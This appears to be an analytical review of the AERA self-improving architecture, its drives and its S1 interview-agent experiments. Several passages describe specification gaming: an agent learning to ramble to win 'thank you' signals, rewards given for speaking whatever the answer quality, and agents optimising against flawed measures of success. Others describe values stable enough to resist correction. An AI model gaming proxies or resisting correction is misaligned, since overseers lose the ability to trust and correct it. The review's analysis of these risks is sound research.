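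AERA doesn't have to prove that a change is an improvement before making it, because each change is small and provisional. The agent may always add a model, since a new model's low reliability limits its influence, and it may always delete one that has performed badly. In a 2017 talk also titled *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink said that self-modifications should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. Any "proof" of improvement then comes from what the changes have already achieved.

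This makes self-modification practical, but the agent can discover some mistakes only by making them, and deleting a model does not undo what the agent did with it. A model's low reliability is also only a limited safeguard. Under the 2013 rules, the agent commits to a plan if it foresees no harm to its other goals. It could therefore act on a new model with low reliability if that model offers the only route to a goal and the agent does not yet know enough to foresee the damage.

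Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, answer that proofs may give false comfort, because a machine could prove that every rewrite serves its original measure of success when that measure is itself flawed. This is a good point, but it applies equally to AERA's drives. They propose a class of "experience-based AI", with AERA as its proof of concept, and want researchers to concentrate on educating such systems. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, reports that the recommended grant for the project was $196,650.

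In *About Understanding and Values*, Steunebrink argues informally that systems of this class improve themselves. The argument assumes that the world has regularities and is not too deceptive, that the system adds, deletes and compresses small pieces of knowledge, and that its curiosity keeps leading it to useful experience. S1, the agent in the interview experiments, had no curiosity, so the argument does not cover it. Nivel and colleagues also concede that an agent's changes to itself could be useless in a deceptive or hostile environment.

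### Do fixed drives keep the agent within bounds?

AERA's designers built it so that the agent cannot change its executive, which includes the pattern extractor's algorithm, or how its motivations are managed. The agent's limited knowledge and computing power restrict it further. According to Steunebrink's slides, the agent cannot delete a constraint people have given it.

This boundary is not absolute. A second AERA system can supervise the first and, according to the project's main design report, may modify the first system's code, including the Masterplan. The software also lets an overloaded agent lower the priority of its drives, so it could keep them all and still neglect one.

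A larger problem is that the agent derives its own sub-goals from models it has learned. Steunebrink and colleagues point out that designers could prevent this only by specifying every action in advance, which would make intelligence unnecessary.

The agent also has to judge its success by an observable stand-in for the drive. In the first interview experiment, the sign that it had pleased the interviewer was a "thank you" or a new question. If an interviewer tended to say "thank you" to cut off a guest who rambled, an agent playing the guest would treat each "thank you" as an unexpected success, and its pattern extractor would find rambling among the events before it. The agent could then learn to ramble in order to please, without any change to its drives. In the second experiment, the programmers gave the agent models that rewarded an interviewee for speaking, whether or not the answers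 were good.

More recent systems face the same difficulty. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluator*, observe that self-improving systems tend to get better for a while and then level off, at a point that depends partly on how well their designers measure improvement. Their example is a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps whichever version passes more tests. AERA similarly depends on the hand-written models that connect its drives to things it can observe.

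Steunebrink accepts that fixed constraints are not enough, and that the agent must also understand how its actions could violate them and feel compelled to respect them. Steunebrink hopes that a constraint will become a stable value as the agent connects it to more of its knowledge, while people can still switch the agent off. This is why Steunebrink gives teachers more responsibility than programmers, and suggests laws on who may teach a "baby AGI". But a value stable enough to resist bad influences would also resist correction by a teacher who had made a mistake. Fixed drives limit which goals an agent can start from, but do not ensure that it pursues them in a way its designers would accept.

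### The limits of 2013 and what followed

The first limitation Nivel and colleagues acknowledged was that S1 lacked curiosity. It could not form a hypothesis and test it with its own experiment. The project had tried "motor babbling", in which an agent makes movements to see what happens, but programmers had to write the goals for it and insert them at the right moments, so the team did not allow it in S1. Steunebrink later proposed basing curiosity on an analysis of how well the agent's models perform, but presented no results. Thórisson and Talbot's sandbox partly addresses this limitation, because the agent tries out new variants even when its predictions are correct.

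The agent also struggled with hidden causes because it can link only events that it observes. Thórisson and Talbot explain that even a perfectly regular process looks partly random to an agent that cannot see one of the relevant variables. They accept that some of the agent's models will therefore be wrong some of the time. OpenAERA lists a 2023 paper by Eberding and Thórisson on causal reasoning under uncertainty, so the group was still working on related questions a decade later.

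S1 also could not recognise that two things are similar or equivalent, an ability that would let it apply old knowledge to new cases. Sheikhlar, Thórisson and Eberding worked on this problem in a 2020 paper on transfer learning, and Sheikhlar's later doctoral work included learning by analogy. In *ActPC-Chem*, Goertzel (2024) mentions another attempt, which combined AERA with Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS.

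The 2013 software restricts its models to linear functions and approximates more complicated relationships by applying these functions repeatedly. This restriction has received less attention. Thórisson and Talbot do not restrict their models this way, but their example, which predicts the path of a ball in Pong, is also linear.

It is still unclear whether AERA can scale up. In 2013, Nivel and colleagues said it was too early to claim their approach worked in general. They planned to build more prototypes and to have agents compile frequently used sequences of models into faster machine code. Five years later, Thórisson and Talbot still listed generality and scaling among the questions to investigate. Goertzel, an AGI researcher who works on a rival architecture, says AERA is probably the closest anyone has come to a scalable version of "algorithmic chemistry", in which many small programs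 keep rewriting one another. He adds that nobody has run such a system at anything near the scale of modern neural networks.

In *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, Thórisson (2020) hypothesizes that a machine of this kind could learn about any phenomenon if its seed refers to things it can observe from the start and each new phenomenon shares at least one feature with what it already knows. The seed therefore affects what the agent can learn long after its programmers wrote it.

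### AERA and the self-improving agents of 2026

The OpenAERA website calls AERA the "only implementable / implemented system in existence" for bounded recursive self-improvement. The claim is undated and hard to defend in 2026. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of the field, defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system for further work and improvement. AERA fits this definition, but so do many systems built around language models.

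Self-improving systems now have a literature of their own. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement, cites at least seven surveys of self-improving or self-evolving agents, one of them co-written by Schmidhuber. *CARE* (2026) applies self-improvement to customer-service agents in production. Other methods also set bounds on self-improvement, as AERA does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen and colleagues (2026), covers methods from "bounded self-refinement" to autonomous research.

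*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* describes a program that improves other programs by repeatedly querying the language model GPT-4. Its developers ran the program on itself, and the new version did better on a small set of tasks. They say this is not full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 stayed the same. AERA also falls short of this stricter standard, because its executive and learning algorithm never change.

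AERA improves differently from these systems. It revises explicit models of cause and effect while it carries out its task, and can begin to do so after a single surprising event, whereas the coding agent described by Shen and colleagues changes its program between rounds of testing. AERA may well be the only system that combines a hand-written seed, protected drives and real-time causal learning, but other systems also improve themselves. In 2016 Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber themselves expected better systems of the same class to overtake it.

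## What AERA agents have been shown to learn

Most of the evidence about what AERA can learn comes from two experiments with S1, an agent that watched two people talk and then took the place of one of them. Nivel and colleagues reported both experiments in 2013. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, a paper by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues for a conference in Lisbon in July 2014, gives further details.

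An earlier prototype had gone through four sessions, in which it made random movements to find out what its commands did, watched an interview, played the interviewee and then played the interviewer. Nivel and colleagues counted 21 models and composite states, of which the prototype had learned 16 (76%) and they had written 5. But they had to rewrite eight of the learned items by hand so that their speech-processing programs could refer to them. If those eight count as hand-written, the learned share drops to 38%. The prototype could not learn words, and as interviewer it worked through a list of tasks that the programmers had given it.

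### A video call with avatars

In the S1 experiments, one person interviewed another in a simulated video call. Each saw the other on a screen as an avatar, an animated figure on the far side of a desk with objects on it. Motion sensors tracked both people's heads and arms, and the avatars copied their movements.

S1 received the positions and angles of the avatars' body parts as numbers, and two programs processed the speech for it, so it did not have to interpret images or raw sound. A Microsoft speech recogniser supplied the words and timed each one to within about a tenth of a second. Prosodica, which analysed prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech), gave S1 the pitch of a voice and the times when the speaker started and stopped. After watching for long enough, S1 could take over either avatar and talk to a person in real time.

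The seed gave S1:

- commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing, pointing and speaking
- categories for what it perceived, such as an object's type and colour, a person's role, and speech
- models of what its commands do, for example that grabbing attaches an object to the hand
- a few top-level goals, such as pleasing the interviewer.

For the second experiment, the team added models that rewarded the interviewee for speaking and others that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak.

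The seed had to include the models of commands because S1, unlike the prototype, could not learn them through random movements. S1 still had to work out how people use such actions together with words in a conversation.

### Experiment 1: moving cubes and spheres

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to move three cubes and two spheres, each red or blue, around the table. The interviewer used about a dozen words, in short instructions such as "take a blue cube" and "put it there", and the interviewee did not speak. The team hypothesised only that S1 would learn at least some of the behaviour it saw.

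S1 watched the conversation for about 2.5 minutes, or roughly 17 turns. It then interacted with a person, and the team found no mistakes, restarts or self-corrections in 10 minutes of its performance.

As interviewer, S1 learned that it could get an object moved by asking for it, although its seed only covered moving things with its own hand. It asked for a cube, waited until the interviewee had picked it up, and then said where to put it. It also learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture.

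S1 used AERA's scheduling to interpret the word "it". According to Nivel and colleagues, S1 took "it" to mean the object getting most of its attention, which was the target of its most valuable goals. Once the interviewee has picked up a cube, the next step towards a "thank you" is putting that cube in the right place, so "it" is the cube. This method needs no grammar rules, but the task made "it" easy to interpret. In ordinary conversation, people often use "it" for things that have little to do with the listener's goals, and the method would probably fail there.

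### Experiment 2: an interview about recycling

The second experiment was closer to a real interview. The table held an aluminium can, a glass bottle, a plastic bottle, a cardboard box, a newspaper and a wooden cube. The interviewer asked what the objects were made of and about the methods, costs and benefits of recycling them. Both people now spoke, using a vocabulary of 100 words and full sentences such as "Glass is made by melting together several minerals." The team gave S1 no grammar or list of permitted sentences.

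This time S1 watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns. Afterwards it could conduct the interview in either role from the first question to the last. It put words in the right order, gave suitable answers, and could pick up an object while referring to it as "this". The team checked about 15 minutes of video and again found no errors.

S1 needed about 480 times as much observation as in the first experiment, although the vocabulary was only about eight times as large. The team attributes this to the far greater number of ways words can combine in longer sentences. Two experiments cannot show how learning time grows with the difficulty of a task, but this is a steep increase for a system whose designers had criticised conventional machine learning for needing enormous numbers of examples. Nivel and colleagues also note that all the question-and-answer pairs S1 observed were correct and consistent,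 and that incorrect language would have raised the observation time well above 20 hours.

The most interesting result comes from interviews with a time limit. S1 had watched the interviewer interrupt the interviewee when time was about to run out. When S1 was the interviewer, the human interviewee deliberately took longer than usual over the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and its goals would fail, so it interrupted.

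A program that only copied the interruptions it had seen would not be expected to react to slow answers early on. The test is therefore better evidence than the error counts that S1 had learned why interviewers interrupt as well as when. But the team describes the test in a single paragraph and does not say how many times they ran it or how often S1 interrupted when it should not have.

### Comparing the timing of people and S1

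The team also used t-pattern analysis to compare S1 with the people it had watched. Magnus Magnusson developed this method for finding sequences of events that recur with similar timing. The software checks whether one event follows another at about the same interval more often than would be expected by chance. If so, it treats the two as a single event and looks for longer patterns that contain them.

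An AERA agent can pick up patterns like the following one from the human conversations. The interviewer asks a question, looks at the table and then looks back at the interviewee. The interviewee looks at the table, begins to answer and looks back at the interviewer.

Experienced coders labelled events like these in frame-by-frame recordings of three situations: two people talking, S1 as interviewer, and S1 as interviewee. By default, a pattern had to occur at least three times and be significant at the 0.0005 level, meaning chance alone would produce it less than once in 2,000 tries.

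In the second experiment, the most frequent pattern in all three situations was a question followed by an answer, with similar timing. A pattern of 49 events also occurred in the same order in all three and covered 77% of their combined time. S1 took turns slightly more slowly than people typically do. The team considered its pace much closer to human conversation than that of Gandalf, an agent Thórisson had built in the 1990s.

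The human pairs produced more complex patterns than the pairs that included S1. Nivel and colleagues attribute this to S1's smaller repertoire and to its learning process, which had simplified what it saw. They consider the simplification harmless because S1 still achieved its goals. That is reasonable for a controller, but viewers might find a television host dull if its repertoire were noticeably smaller than its guests'.

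The significance levels reported for the first experiment are inconsistent. The caption to the list of common patterns gives 0.0005, but the list itself gives 0.005 for some patterns and 0.05 for others. A level of 0.05 is weak support, because software that searches many possible sequences will find some that meet it by chance.

More importantly, t-patterns describe when people speak and move, so they can't show whether an answer is right. An agent that promptly gave the wrong fact about glass bottles would produce the same pattern of questions and answers. The analysis supports the claim that S1 learned to take turns and coordinate speech with gestures. The evidence that it answered correctly is the team's inspection of the videos.

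### How much do zero errors prove?

The absence of errors was partly a condition for ending the training, which makes it less surprising. Nivel and colleagues write that in the second experiment S1 observed until it could perform either role without mistakes. The 2013 report gives a slightly different rule, that S1 observed until it accurately predicted all the major types of event. Reaching this level is an achievement, but the time S1 took to reach it is more informative. Neither account shows how S1's performance improved during training.

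The test was also too short to rule out an error rate of up to about 3% per turn. In the conversations S1 watched, a turn took about 9 seconds, so 15 minutes would contain about 100 turns. If S1 had a 3% chance of making a mistake in each turn, it would still get through 100 turns without one about 5% of the time. The 2013 report mentions recordings of "tens of minutes each", which would lower the 3% limit somewhat.

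Other conditions also favoured S1. The people it watched in the first experiment were two of its developers, and the wording of the 2013 report suggests the same was true in the second. S1 then talked to one of the people it had observed, and someone who knows a system well can avoid its weak points without meaning to. The speech recogniser often reported words that nobody had said, so in the second experiment the team filtered its output to the 100 allowed words. The accounts do not define what counted as an error or say who inspected the videos.

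Nivel and colleagues reply that the participants were not trained actors and had no script beyond their limited vocabulary and set of actions. They conversed in real time, occasionally made mistakes, and never repeated their actions exactly. S1 therefore had to respond to situations that differed from those it had seen. The team concludes there is "good reason to believe" that S1's skills would extend to a wider group of people.

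The lack of a script makes it unlikely that S1 was replaying a recording, but it does not show that S1 could cope with a stranger, who might speak faster, gesture differently or ask something unexpected. The team could have tested this by having a few people from outside the project join S1 at the virtual table.

A bigger gap is that S1 was not compared with another system. It observed 8,000 turns about one topic and six objects, so it probably heard many of the questions repeatedly. A much simpler program that stored each question with the answer that followed might also have answered correctly. The team says that S1 produces sentences from generalised models, but neither account gives an example of a new sentence that S1 composed. This makes it hard to assess the 2014 paper's claim that S1 learned the meaning of complex sentences as well as their form.

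### The promised host and the one that arrived

S1 met some of the aims in the project's grant application and fell well short of others.

| What the team promised | What S1 did |
|---|---|
| Host a 10-minute television programme | Conducted mock interviews, which the team recorded for about 15 minutes in total |
| Interview human guests | Interviewed a person it had already observed, on one topic |
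| Use speech and gestures of the face, body, arms and hands | Used speech and gestures of the arms, hands and head |
| Match the social skills of an average television host | Came close to the turn-taking of the two people it had watched |
| Measure the result by a formal method | The team used t-pattern analysis for timing and judged errors from video |

S1 went beyond the promise in one respect by learning to be the guest as well as the host. The team's broader aim was a general architecture, and Nivel and colleagues infer from S1's success that its successors could handle "a vast number of tasks and environments". They argue that AERA represents knowledge in the same way whatever the domain. That makes other applications possible in principle, but two experiments with the same kind of conversation cannot show that an agent would learn equally well in other domains.

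### Tests since 2013

OpenAERA now states that AERA agents "excel at handling novelty", meaning situations, data and tasks that their programmers could not anticipate. Its introduction to the system gives no test results to support this.

The Reykjavik group designed a suitable test, described in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues, 2021). They used the cart-pole task, in which a program balances an upright pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Once a program had learned this, they reversed the controls, so that the command for left moved the cart right. After it had trained with the reversed controls, they switched them back. A program passed a stage when it kept the pole up for an average of 195 time steps, or 3.9 seconds, over 100 consecutive attempts.

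They tested four reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards, and OpenNARS for Applications, a system based on Pei Wang's NARS. All five got much worse when the controls changed. After the controls returned to normal, only OpenNARS for Applications performed about as well as it had at first, which suggests that it had kept what it had learned. The reinforcement learners had to learn the original task again, though two, the Q-learner and the double deep Q-network, did so faster each time.

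AERA was not among the five. This is a pity, because the experiment is relevant to the central claim of AERA's designers. An AERA agent should in theory be able to keep its old models, learn a pre-condition that blocks them while the controls are reversed, and use them again later. Including AERA would also have allowed the experimental comparison with NARS that the AERA team proposed in 2013.

*Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (Rörbeck, 2022) assessed the potential of AERA and NARS to explain their own behaviour automatically, and used a task in which a hand grabs a sphere to illustrate how AERA might do it. Rörbeck considers both systems good candidates because they can inspect their own knowledge. Thórisson, Rörbeck and colleagues developed the idea further in *Explicit Goal-Driven Autonomous Self-Explanation Generation* (2023).

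In *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (2024), Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson next proposed an agent that treats each plan as a claim and looks for facts that would defeat it. In their example, an agent on its way to a water hole sees a dark shape on the path. The shape could be a snake, which would defeat the plan, so the agent throws a stone to see whether it moves. If asked why it threw the stone, the agent could explain using the same reasoning. The researchers adapted existing software so that AERA's display program can show such arguments as diagrams, but the paper contains no experiment.

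The same paper states that AERA "currently doesn't handle multiple conflicting goals or competing ways to achieve them", although the 2013 documents describe in detail how it simulates rival plans and chooses between them. Either the software has since lost this ability or it never worked as fully as those documents suggest. Today's AERA may therefore not be able to do everything in the original design.

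The most direct later test is in Arash Sheikhlar's doctoral work, which addresses S1's inability to recognise similarities and its lack of active experimentation. Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024), like Thórisson and Talbot, want an agent to check its generalisations by acting on them. *Autonomous Causal Generalization* (Sheikhlar, 2025) presents a mechanism that uses an agent's familiarity with past situations to guide which causal hypotheses it forms and explores. The mechanism can use bad analogies as well as good ones to invent new approaches to a task.

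Sheikhlar built this mechanism into AERA and, according to the thesis abstract, tested it on "multiple robot learning tasks as a proof of concept". These tests take AERA beyond conversation. A proof of concept shows that a mechanism can work, but not how well it compares with other methods or handles harder tasks. These appear to be the most recent published tests of an AERA agent.
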